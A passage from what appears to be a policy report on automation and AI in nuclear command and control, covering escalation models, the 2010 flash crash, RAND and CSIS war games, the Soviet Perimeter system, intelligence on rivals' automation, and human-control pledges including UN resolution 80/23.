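To avoid this, A would have to know b. The value of b depends on which of A's acts B's sensors can detect, how threatening B's software rates them, and whether B has raised its settings for the crisis. B has good reason to keep all of this secret.

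### What a human pause changes

Ten replies from each side take 20 seconds if each reply takes one second, and five days if an officer spends six hours on each. If the officers approve whatever the software recommends, the number of drones ends up the same either way.

A pause helps if people use it to change the reply. After the first round, B has sent 80 drones instead of the 30 that A expected, so an officer given six hours could see that the estimate of b was wrong, or a leader could use the hotline. A can also calm the exchange alone. Even if a and b both started at 1.1, A could halve a to 0.55 and the exchange would settle, with A at 253 drones. The American officers who noticed the Soviet alert during Able Archer 83 did not respond to it, which corresponds to a = 0 in the model.

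People may not use the time well. Johnson's *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* cites research in which putting a human in the loop did not appear to eliminate automation bias. People may also put less effort into a task they share with a machine, as they do when they share one with colleagues.

Commanders may also want to remove the pause because they fear that a faster enemy will exploit it. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, reports that Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans of "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for people to control. It warns that leaders who hand control to machines for this reason might be unable to manage escalation and would find it harder to end the war.

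The model leaves out a great deal. It measures every step on one scale, although jamming a satellite is not equivalent to any number of drones. It keeps a and b fixed, although frightened leaders may react more strongly and tired ones less. It also assumes that neither side runs out of drones or withdraws any. Because it has no threshold, it would miss the case where a state that launches on warning goes from a small step to a nuclear one even though ab is far below 1.

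The model also leaves out the time that forces need to move. Software can take only a second to recommend dispersing launchers, but the trucks carrying them need much longer to drive away. Replies within seconds are realistic mainly for cyber defence, jamming and missile interception, where waiting for a human decision could make the defence fail, according to a 2020 article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan.

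### The flash crash of 2010

Financial markets provide a well-documented case of automated systems reacting to one another. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' account of the group's selling program, which aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The more others traded, the faster it would sell.

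Some of the first buyers were high-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell very quickly and avoid holding much. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they soon had to sell what they had bought. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under the seller's rule, that volume called for about 2,400 more sales, even though the programs were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth.

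The price of the E-mini contract fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, according to the extract from the official report in Mother Jones (2010). Then an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and within 23 minutes it was nearly back to where it had started. The safeguard covered only the E-mini. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 other securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40.

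The fast traders' programs did not malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues compared their trading on 6 May with the three days before and found that the pattern did not change while prices fell. In an earlier version of the study, they concluded that these traders had contributed to the crash but had not caused it. In 2015 the US Department of Justice accused a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, of using a computer to place large sell orders and cancel them before anyone could accept them. If those orders helped to set off the crash, false information also contributed to it.

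The programs resemble two armed forces in one respect, though they differ in several others. Each program followed a rule that made sense to its owner, and together the programs produced a result that hardly any of the owners wanted.

The exchange that paused trading during the flash crash had authority over everyone in its market and could stop them all at once. No institution can do this to two governments. Buyers came back after the pause because shares in sound companies had become cheap, but nobody would profit from stepping between two navies. Exchanges also cancelled some of the most extreme trades, but the sinking of a ship can't be undone. The trading programs had dealt with one another every day, under regulators who could later reconstruct events to the second. Rival military systems have had little such contact, and neither state would hand over its records. The flash crash is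 therefore good evidence that such a spiral can happen between machines, but it doesn't show how likely one is between states.

### A war game with autonomous forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) describes a RAND war game that explored this kind of escalation between militaries. The players acted out a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States and American allies such as Japan had all deployed large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation article lists the moves in order.

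1. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", China's central AI decision-support system. This had little effect because the carrier was not very modern.
2. Japan and the United States held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and set their ships' missile defences to work fully autonomously. China only watched.
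3. On the advice of its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
4. China then used submarines, AI and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank a cargo ship that had no crew.
5. Japan and the United States sent out forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their uncrewed aircraft, and they sank a Chinese submarine with its crew on board. These were the first deaths.
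6. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which withdrew after taking casualties. China declared victory, and the game ended. The American side said it would otherwise have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers.

China may have thought that sinking an empty ship and shooting down empty aircraft carried little risk, because nobody had died. Japan and the United States considered these attacks unacceptable. In the model's terms, China rated its own step as smaller than its opponents did, so their reply was bigger than China had reason to expect.

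RAND lists the speed of autonomous systems as a cause of inadvertent escalation in the game, but the summary of the moves shows confusion more clearly than it shows an effect of speed. The one-ship blockade baffled the Americans, but they had time to puzzle over it, and a human decision led to the first deaths.

The players also used the machines to send signals, for example by switching systems to a more autonomous setting to show resolve. The opponent has to notice and understand such a change. China did not react in the second move, so it is unclear whether the Chinese players did either. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Laird, who contributed to the RAND study, imagines a government that slows its attacks to leave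 room for talks. If the other side has programmed its weapons to exploit every tactical opportunity, they may respond to the lull by advancing. They may also mistake a show of resolve for preparations to attack. The simple model includes only escalation, so it cannot represent a misread attempt to de-escalate.

The mix of people and machines also mattered. Japan and the United States mostly had people make the decisions and put machines in the field. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND thought this was safer, since people can hold back and losing a drone is less painful than losing a crew. China let AI make many decisions and put people in the ships. This was more dangerous, but it gave China the initiative and left its opponents mostly reacting. A government that looks to the game for military lessons will be tempted to copy China.

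The evidence is thin, though. It comes from one game, and other players might have made other choices. The machines in the game were hypothetical, because neither country had deployed such forces on a large scale in 2020. RAND calls the study exploratory and limits it to conventional war, so it offers no direct evidence about how nuclear forces would respond.

### Different ideas of deterrence

The Americans' confusion about the blockade suggests that two states' software could disagree because their designers understand deterrence differently. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) develops this argument for Russia and the West.

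In English, to deter means to discourage an act by threatening a response. The Russian term for strategic deterrence, *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*, is closer to "strategic restraining" or "holding back". It covers military and non-military measures, in peace and war, and includes acting early to limit what an opponent can do. Under its 2024 nuclear doctrine, Russia also aims to keep the opponent uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation, whereas Western governments, according to Zatsepina, prefer transparency.

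Suppose Russia responds to a crisis by jamming signals, moving missile units and issuing vague nuclear warnings to hold NATO back. Western software designed on the assumption that states threaten first and act later might classify these measures as the opening of an attack. Russian software might classify a quiet NATO reinforcement, which NATO planners see as purely defensive, as an attempt to restrain Russia that requires an early response. Both programs could produce these results while working as their makers intended.

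People already make such mistakes. Zatsepina cites the specialists Michael Kofman and Anya Fink, who reject a common Western belief that Russia counts on having more kinds of small nuclear weapon than the United States. They think Russia counts on the United States having less at stake in a war near Russia's borders. A program built on the common belief might recommend deploying more small American weapons, which would do little to change Russian minds if Kofman and Fink are right.

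Russian military thinkers are also interested in "reflexive control", which means shaping what an opponent perceives so that its own reasoning leads it to the choice Russia wants. Software with predictable reactions would be a natural target. But the method requires a detailed understanding of how the opponent reasons, and Zatsepina warns that attempting it could cause accidental escalation if the two sides misunderstand each other's software.

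Zatsepina's analysis is conceptual. Zatsepina draws on doctrines, speeches and other scholars' work, and makes no claims about what AI Russia has put into its nuclear decision-making. The closest the analysis comes is a 2021 statement in which Russian Defence Ministry experts recommended using AI to analyse the political and military situation for decisions on nuclear forces, with officials keeping the final say. The statement is not evidence of a working system.

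VRYAN makes the argument more plausible, because the KGB interpreted the program's scores using its own assumption about American intentions. But people supplied that assumption, and they could have misread the United States without a computer. Software would add to the danger if it made such an assumption harder to notice or acted on it before anyone could object. It could also reduce the danger, because specialists have written a great deal about *sderzhivanie*, and a language model could give a president both the Russian and the Western reading of an event if its designers or users asked for them. But Russia is deliberately vague about its thresholds, so even software that interpreted the concept perfectly could not determine where they lie.

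### Could better information calm a crisis?

Several scholars whom Zatsepina cites expect AI to help by analysing complicated situations more accurately, improving threat detection or letting leaders rehearse a crisis. In the model, good information lowers a. Suppose A's software correctly identifies three-quarters of B's activity as a reply to A's own drones, and A answers only the rest. Then a falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and A's 100 drones grow to 119 instead of 278.

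Better sensors could also raise a, because A can respond only to movements it detects. Launchers that left their shelters unnoticed twenty years ago would now appear on a screen within minutes. The effect therefore depends on whether A gets better at explaining B's movements as fast as it gets better at detecting them.

Zatsepina rejects the hopeful view because it relies on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which rivals seldom have. This objection is too broad, since a program that recognises a sunlit cloud prevents a false alarm whether or not the rival trusts it. The objection is stronger for software that judges a rival's intentions, because the rival may be trying to deceive it.

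*Algorithmic Stability* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the most direct test of the pessimists' fears, a pair of games held in 2023. CSIS recruited 29 players with at least ten years' experience in national security to advise a fictional nuclear power whose rival was threatening its ally. The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups, only one of which knew how far the rival had adopted AI.

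Most differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. In the first round, over 60 per cent of players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and sanctions. In the later rounds, after the rival had attacked, the groups gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it, and criticises others for warning of "flash wars" without having tested the idea.

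The game cannot support such a broad conclusion. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the comparison measures the effect of knowing about the rival's AI rather than of AI itself. The organisers also scripted the rival's moves in advance, so the players could not provoke or calm it, whereas in an escalation spiral each side reacts to the other. With only 29 players, the games could easily have missed a moderate effect, and CSIS asks for more players and more variations.

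Players' choices did differ in some ways depending on whether they knew about the rival's AI. Those who knew chose the mildest signals 10 times in the first round, compared with 4 times for those who did not. Players who did not know chose medium-strength measures 23 times, compared with 14 for the other group, to test the rival's abilities and resolve. In the last round, after large conventional attacks, they also hit back harder, though without nuclear weapons, and this difference was statistically significant. They hoped that a strong blow would end the fighting and make up for what they did not know.

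The players also wanted to send more reconnaissance aircraft and other sensors to find out how the rival was using AI. Some worried that the rival would feel pressure to deploy forces in response, but they thought the information was worth the risk.

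## How states find out what a rival has automated

Sensors alone might not have given the players in the CSIS game the information they wanted. The United States watched a test of Perimeter in 1984, but the public did not learn the test's purpose until 1993, when people who knew about the system talked to Bruce Blair.

### The test of November 1984

By tracking the two missiles launched on 13 November 1984, American intelligence could establish when and where each took off, where it went and probably what type it was. In these respects the launches looked ordinary. To learn that the first missile had sent a launch order to the second, an analyst would have had to intercept and understand the transmission, or hear about it from someone involved.

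American analysts knew that their picture of Soviet forces was incomplete. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict*, an intelligence estimate from the mid-1980s, described the Soviet command system and had an annex on "Key Intelligence Gaps". It is unclear when anyone in Washington worked out what the test had been. Some officials knew at least part of the story by 1993, when Blair wrote that they had confirmed key details of accounts from the system's Russian designers and operators.

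*Nuclear threat from beyond the grave* (Cornwell, 1993) reported that the Pentagon had no comment on Blair's article and that other specialists thought its claim unlikely but not impossible. Years later, a journalist told James Woolsey, who had been head of the CIA at the time, that the Soviets had built a doomsday device. He replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that", according to an extract published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. His reply is weak evidence of what the CIA had known, since a former director might pretend to be surprised.

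Blair's article largely settled what the command rockets were for. On the types of rocket, *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* later cited both Blair and a 1994 history from the Dnipropetrovsk factory that built Soviet missiles. The article left unclear whether a person made the last decision. Blair had mentioned a small team that carried out mechanical procedures. Cornwell's summary, published the same day, left out the team and concluded that if Blair was right, "no human hand in Russia" could reverse a sensor's mistake.

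### Four witnesses

John Hines put the question to former Soviet officials for the Pentagon study of Soviet intentions.

| Witness | Former job | Interview | Record | Account of the automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korobushin | Deputy chief of staff of the missile forces | 10 December 1992 | Notes | In place, but off until a crisis |
| Danilevich | Adviser on doctrine in the General Staff | 14 December 1992 | Tape | The Soviets considered it and rejected it |
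| Kataev | Defence official in the Communist Party's Central Committee | 23 June 1993 | Notes | In place; a leader could hand control to the sensors |
| Surikov | Missile engineer | 11 September 1993 | Notes | He designed it, and nobody built it |

*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that several interviewees said the Soviets had deployed the trigger. In the four interviews it cites, only Korobushin and Kataev said so.

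These two accounts are not independent. The National Security Archive's *Interviews and Discussions with Cold-War Era Planners and Analysts* shows that Korobushin spoke in Kataev's office, with Kataev taking part. Hines and colleagues tried to question people alone so they would not intimidate one another or mix up their memories, but sometimes had to include the people who arranged the interviews. Kataev's version also differs from Blair's. In The Black Vault's *The Crowded Path to Unlimited Soviet Arsenals*, a copy of the Pentagon's release, Kataev describes sensors that would fire each command rocket locally, whereas Blair described a central station that radioed the order to distant rockets.

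The denials have weaknesses too. Danilevich's words are unclear on the tape at the point where he seems to say whether the system existed. The transcriber's guess in the National Security Archive copy is "not being realized?". Surikov would have known what happened to his own design, but perhaps not whether another team built something similar later.

Honest witnesses could contradict one another because each knew only part of the system. Three former Soviet officials, for example, disagreed about limited nuclear strikes. Korobushin said that the Soviets had never considered them, even in theory. Danilevich said that the General Staff had designed such options, including one that would have sent six missiles to Europe and two to the United States, but did not normally involve the missile forces in this planning. Kataev knew that officers had studied limited strikes but said that the political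 leadership always rejected them.

According to Burr and Savranskaya, the interviewers knew that time and selective memory distort testimony, but argued that written records can rarely show why somebody made a decision. The interviews show why some Soviet engineers wanted an automatic trigger and why some generals feared it. The best evidence on whether the Soviets installed one is still the 1985 memo in which a senior official complained that planners were neglecting such a system.

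The number of books and articles about Perimeter also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* says that there is "almost no information" about Russia's command system and names Blair, Yarynich and one other author as its sources. Some descriptions are vague enough to fit either a machine acting alone or three officers in a bunker. For example, a text on the Russia Matters website says that the Dead Hand allows a launch "without oversight or real-time commands from national leadership".

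### What an analyst can use today

Missiles under test transmit radio measurements, called telemetry, which other states can often intercept. Unencrypted telemetry can reveal how a missile accelerates and how many warheads it releases, but not who or what ordered the launch. A complete recording from the second missile in the November 1984 test would probably have shown only a normal flight.

Satellite images are best at finding large structures. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. A 1972 treaty on missile defence allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. Its position and direction exposed the violation, and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to dismantle it. Images are much less useful for studying command posts. Russian newspapers wrote in the 1990s about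 a vast bunker under Yamantau Mountain in the Urals, and according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, it is quite possible that its staff would launch the retaliation if the leadership died. A photograph of the mountain could confirm the digging but could not show what the computers inside do.

Anyone with suitable telescopes or radars can track an early-warning satellite. Its orbit shows which missile fields it can observe and when. A satellite that stops correcting its orbit has probably failed. Forden and colleagues used this kind of geometry to explain the Soviet false alarm of September 1983. The orbit does not show how bright a spot must be before the software reports a missile.

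Published doctrine is easy to obtain, but a rival may not believe it. Danilevich said that for most of the 1970s the Soviets dismissed American theories of limited nuclear war as deception or the work of academics. The United States was in fact planning limited options, so the Soviets had rejected accurate information.

Procurement records show what a government is paying for. SIPRI looks for clues about nuclear systems in general defence programmes. It found that the US agency that analyses satellite images planned a $700 million programme to label data for machine learning, and that India planned 50 surveillance satellites with AI. Russia is reportedly developing an AI control capability for the S-500, an air-defence system meant to stop ballistic missiles as well as aircraft. These are plans, and a contract does not prove that the product works or that anyone has connected it to nuclear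 forces. The newest evidence on China, Richter and Tom's review, covers technical writing rather than purchases.

Finding no trace of automation is stronger evidence of its absence in an open country than in a secretive one. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival has automated some task, then searches its public contracts and finds nothing. If such a contract would appear in public nine times out of ten, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. If it would appear one time in ten, the chance only falls to 18 per cent. Saltini (2023) notes in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* that governments discuss generative AI for their armed forces without mentioning nuclear weapons, but that this silence does not show what they plan. Saltini also found that most of the published research was about the United States, and commissioned reviews of Chinese, French,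 Russian and British writing to fill the gap.

Exercises and alerts reveal how people use the equipment, if the other side notices them. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces only a few times and on a limited scale, and American intelligence did not detect it. Hoffman's book, as Beudot summarises it, describes officers who received launch orders in Soviet exercises and tried to call headquarters to check that they were real. An eavesdropper might have learned this, but no photograph could have shown it.

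Former insiders can explain how all these parts fit together, but they usually talk late. Blair's informants and Hines's witnesses spoke after the Cold War, when it was less risky. Russian and Chinese officers who spoke as freely today could expect prison.

### Why software is harder to assess than missiles

Danilevich said that Soviet engineers could build at most 200 missile silos a year. American satellites could count the silos, which did not move, but satellites cannot see software. The same computers in the same building can run software that requires an officer's permission or software that does not, and an update could replace one with the other overnight. An analyst who managed to obtain the code would have to obtain it again after every update.

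Even the state that owns the program may not know how it would behave in a war. Rule-based systems cope badly with unforeseen situations, and Horowitz and colleagues write that learning systems can pick up behaviour their designers did not intend. A test flight shows fairly well how far a missile will fly in wartime, but nobody can test either kind of system in a real war between nuclear powers.

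A state can also mislead itself with its own software. In 1972 the Soviet General Staff showed Brezhnev and other leaders the results of a computer model in which an American first strike killed 80 million Soviet citizens. Danilevich said planners artificially lowered the predicted damage in later models by adding coefficients, for example by assuming that a share of the warheads would fail. An American spy who stole the later results would have learned what Soviet leaders were being told, which is useful, but not what nuclear war would do to the Soviet Union.

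Software depends on things that outsiders can find. A program that detects missiles needs satellites or radars, and a large machine-learning model needs data, chips and skilled staff. SIPRI lists poor hardware and a weak industrial base among the limits on military AI. An analyst can therefore sometimes rule out a capability with confidence, even without knowing how an existing program works.

### Which evidence answers which question

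| What a rival needs to know | Most useful evidence | Likely confidence |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | Images of radars and satellite orbits for the sensors; insiders for the rule that combines their signals | High about the large sensors, low about the rule |
| When is it switched on? | Alerts, exercises and radio traffic | Moderate at best |
| Who can stop it, and in how much time? | Laws and doctrine for who has authority; exercises and insiders for how people behave | Moderate about authority, low about behaviour |
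| What does it do when communications fail? | Insiders and secret documents | Low |
| What could fool it? | Physics and past false alarms for sensors; the owner's test results for software | Moderate for sensors, low for software |

The fourth question is the hardest to answer because a state rarely rehearses the loss of its own leaders where others can watch. The Soviet Union did so in November 1984, and the United States recorded the launches without recognising the rehearsal. The answer would matter most to a government considering an attack on command posts, but that government would have to decide without knowing it unless it had a source inside the rival state.

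A state could also try to learn what a rival has automated by breaking into the rival's networks. It might obtain the code itself, but a rival that discovered the intrusion during a crisis could not tell whether the intruder meant to read the software or disable it.

### Deception and two opposite errors

The Soviet Union hid Perimeter, but according to Danilevich, its military also deliberately led American planners to overestimate its nuclear and other advanced technology. Software makes both kinds of deception easier. A government can announce an AI command system that does not exist, or install a real one without putting up a building. Analysts should therefore give more weight to evidence that would be expensive to fake, such as a working radar, than to a speech about AI.

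Analysts can also misjudge a rival by assuming that it thinks as they do. Soviet officers saw from satellite photographs that American missile silos stood close together and had relatively little overhead protection. The Soviets protected their own silos heavily so that the missiles could survive an attack, and Korobushin said they assumed that the Americans had not done so because they meant to fire first. But the United States relied more on submarines for retaliation, so weaker silos did not prove that it planned a first strike. Americans could have made the same mistake. The United States kept armed bombers ready to take off within minutes, but according to Podvig the Soviet Union did not, so an American who used bomber alerts to gauge the readiness of Soviet forces would have misjudged it.

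Analysts who assume that a rival resembles their own state could also miss why it would want a dead hand. The CIA (1986) thought that Soviet leaders probably rated some of their own capabilities lower than American analysts did. If states automate because they fear losing their second strike, an analyst who judged Soviet needs by American estimates of Soviet strength would have underestimated the Soviet leaders' fear.

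The opposite error is to assume the worst. Kataev said that intelligence assessments reaching Soviet leaders were always skewed towards the greatest possible threat, because overestimating an opponent was thought better than underestimating one. This suited an arms industry that wanted orders. According to the interviewers whom Burr and Savranskaya cite, American analysts made both errors. They exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness but came to play down the chance that Soviet leaders would strike first if they believed an American attack was coming.

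The harm a worst-case assumption does depends on how a government acts on it. In 1985 an American planner who wrongly believed that Perimeter was fully automatic would have had one more reason not to attack Moscow, and the mistake would have done little harm. But if the same belief had persuaded the United States to build its own automatic system, it would have created the danger that the worst-case assumption was meant to guard against.

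## Declarations, agreements and checks between nuclear states

The Soviet Union never told the United States what Perimeter could do, so American planners who misread it had no official statement to check their understanding against. Governments now talk more openly about automation and nuclear weapons, but most of their promises cover only the final decision to launch, and none is a treaty.

### Pledges of human control

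The United States, Britain and France have made the broadest pledge. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a joint statement by the three countries to the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly, reiterates a commitment to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch to the warning and advice that come before it, but the word "critical" weakens it, since each government decides for itself which actions are critical. The United States had used similar language in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, under President Biden, so the 2025 statement shows that the Trump administration has kept the policy.

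China's pledge is narrower. On 16 November 2024 Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). This pledge does not cover software that detects missiles or drafts options for a president, as long as a person makes the final decision.

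India has said much the same unilaterally. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) quotes its delegate telling the disarmament committee in November 2025 that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that another Indian representative said in October 2026 that such decisions "should be taken by humans". The first wording sounds like a description of India's own practice and the second like a general principle, but the difference may be a transcription error, since software produced the first transcript.

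These are all policy statements, which a new government could drop. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not yet formally committed to renouncing one.

### The UN resolution of 2025

Mexico tried to get the nuclear states to go further by drafting General Assembly resolution 80/23, which is not legally binding. The resolution demands human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". It also urges the nuclear states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to tell international forums, as far as national security allows, how they put those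 policies into practice.

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*).

The United States, Britain and France said they voted against the resolution because it did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. That does not fully explain their votes, since Australia and Switzerland made similar complaints and voted in favour, and Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. The three that voted against also say they already keep the kind of control that the resolution demands. The request to publish how they do it would have been new for them. Mennesson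 and Harjani suspect that the nuclear states wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct.

Before the vote, Russia's delegate called the initiative premature because governments share no definition of artificial intelligence or of human control, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The delegate said any commitment made without shared definitions would be "speculative in nature" and open to varied interpretations. Russia also wanted nuclear-armed states to discuss the matter among themselves first, because it touches on extremely sensitive issues. It offered no pledge of its own, and the closest public statement to one is the 2021 recommendation by Russian Defence Ministry experts that officials should keep the final say, which does not commit the government.

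China's reasoning resembled that of the Western nuclear states, according to Mennesson and Harjani. India said that AI could improve NC3, that governments did not yet agree on the basic concepts and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Pakistan objected that the text ignored nuclear risks from AI outside NC3, as well as differences in how states run their command systems and how much they reveal about them. These reasons for abstaining leave open whether a machine could ever start a Pakistani launch.

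Israel's and North Korea's positions are the hardest to determine. Israel explained its votes on other nuclear resolutions on 30 October and 3 November, and North Korea did so on 30 October, but neither discussed AI in those speeches. North Korea's most relevant public text is still its 2022 law, which has a clause on automatic strikes.

On the day of that vote, the Assembly also adopted a broader resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United Nations record lists Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States among the opponents, and none of the other five nuclear-armed states as opposing or abstaining. The American delegation objected to the text as a step towards "a global governance regime", according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan seem willing to discuss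 military AI in general but more cautious about their nuclear command systems.

Pressure from other countries has continued. The Indian news site ETV Bharat (2026) reported on 5 December that 75 states at a conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons had called for all such weapons to stay under human control. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

### The five powers and the Shenzhen declaration

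The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their leaders last made a joint statement on nuclear war in January 2022. In the English text, the White House's *P5 statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races* (2022), they affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Each government also said it would strengthen its measures against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons, but the statement did not mention AI.

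The treaty's members hold a review conference about every five years. The 2026 conference ended in May without an agreed document, although its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House. The conference therefore produced no common position on automation.

The five also hold talks among themselves, which Arms Control Today's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) describes as informal and infrequent meetings of officials, held since 2010 to help the five understand one another's nuclear doctrines. Officials met most recently in New York in the week of 5 October 2026. France, which chairs the process, had proposed talks on reducing strategic risks, the production of material for weapons, nuclear testing and a future security framework. Automation could be discussed as part of reducing strategic risks, but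 none of the five governments has publicly described what the officials discussed.

On 19 November 2026 Presidents Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints the full text. Its four points cover reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear weapons. In the nuclear point, the leaders repeat the 2022 statement that nobody can win a nuclear war and promise "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration does not mention AI, automation or human control.

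Trump said at the summit that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). He did not mention nuclear weapons in the reported remark, and Russia was not part of that agreement. The declaration gives no date for the dialogue, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with its decisions. The declaration is relevant here mainly because the three governments with the largest arsenals have agreed to talk about nuclear risks, and any of them could raise automation in those talks.

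### What "human control" leaves open

The existing statements differ in what they ask people to control.

| Statement | What people are to control | Does it cover warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2025 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | Yes, where the government considers them critical |
| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
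| India, 2025 and 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | All NC3 systems | Yes, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it |
| United States, China and Russia, 2026 | Not mentioned | No |

A warning system might use software to merge satellite and radar data and show officers a single probability of attack. If that figure is wrong, the president may decide freely but on false evidence. This would not breach the 2024 US–China statement, because a person made the decision. Whether it would breach the three-power pledge depends on what "control and involvement" means, since an officer who reads the figure aloud is involved but controls very little.

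Automated advice raises the same difficulty, because a president who picks one of three options drafted by a program has kept the promise to keep a human in the loop, even if the program left out the option to wait. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have no agreed definitions and no way to hold one another to account.

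The pledges mostly do not cover targeting. Software that chooses aim points for a nuclear plan long before a war may or may not be "critical to informing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. A drone that finds an opponent's mobile launchers so that conventional missiles can strike them has no part in that decision, so the pledges do not cover it. Yet the opponent may fear the drone more than any change to American launch procedures.

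None of the statements specifies which human must be in control. If Perimeter passed the final decision to its duty officers, Russia could accurately say that humans had kept control. A state that delegated the decision to a submarine captain could say the same. The pledges do not cover what happens when contact fails, which a rival planning to attack command posts would need to know.

What a promise covers also depends on whether it is about AI or about machines in general. Mennesson and Harjani use "AI" for systems trained on large datasets, not systems that follow pre-programmed rules. By that definition, a simple program that launched missiles after a nuclear explosion and an hour of silence would not be AI, so a promise about AI would not cover it. The first demand in resolution 80/23 avoids this gap because it applies to every NC3 system, but the request to publish policies applies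 only to systems that integrate AI.

### The detargeting pledge of 1994

In January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced in Moscow that by the end of May their countries would no longer aim strategic missiles at each other. The promise was attractive because it required little of either side and anyone could understand it. The five powers renewed it in 2022. The Russian text published by TASS (2022) reaffirms their earlier statements on detargeting and adds that their nuclear weapons are not aimed at one another or at any other state.

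The United States keeps the pledge by aiming its missiles at the open ocean, so one launched by accident would probably land in the sea. Americans would not have the same protection if Russian missiles revert to their wartime targets in an unplanned launch.

A detargeting pledge gives a rival no warning of attack. The warning a rival gets from a promise is the time a state needs to reverse it minus the time the rival needs to notice. An American crew can reportedly load wartime targets in about ten seconds, and a rival might never notice, because satellites cannot see new coordinates in a missile's computer. If a state instead kept its warheads in a depot and needed three days to mount them, and satellites spotted the trucks within one day, its rival would have two days to ask what was happening. The depot figures are illustrative, but the contrast with detargeting does not depend on their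 exact size.

Most promises about human control, like detargeting, could be reversed quickly, because an update or a wartime setting could remove the need for an officer's approval. Such a promise may still be worth having in calm periods, when a state has no strong reason to break it and a false alarm could still cause a disaster. But it would do little to reassure a rival in a crisis, when officers on both sides would expect the settings to change.

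Since 1998, India has sponsored a General Assembly resolution calling for detargeting and de-alerting (making weapons take longer to launch). De-alerting is the more useful of the two because it increases R. Nuclear states that plan to fire before enemy warheads land have resisted it for the same reason.

### Proposed measures and what they would reveal

A confidence-building measure makes one state's conduct easier for another to understand. Governments and researchers have suggested several that relate to automation, and they differ greatly in how much secret information states would have to disclose.

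| Measure | What it would reveal | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
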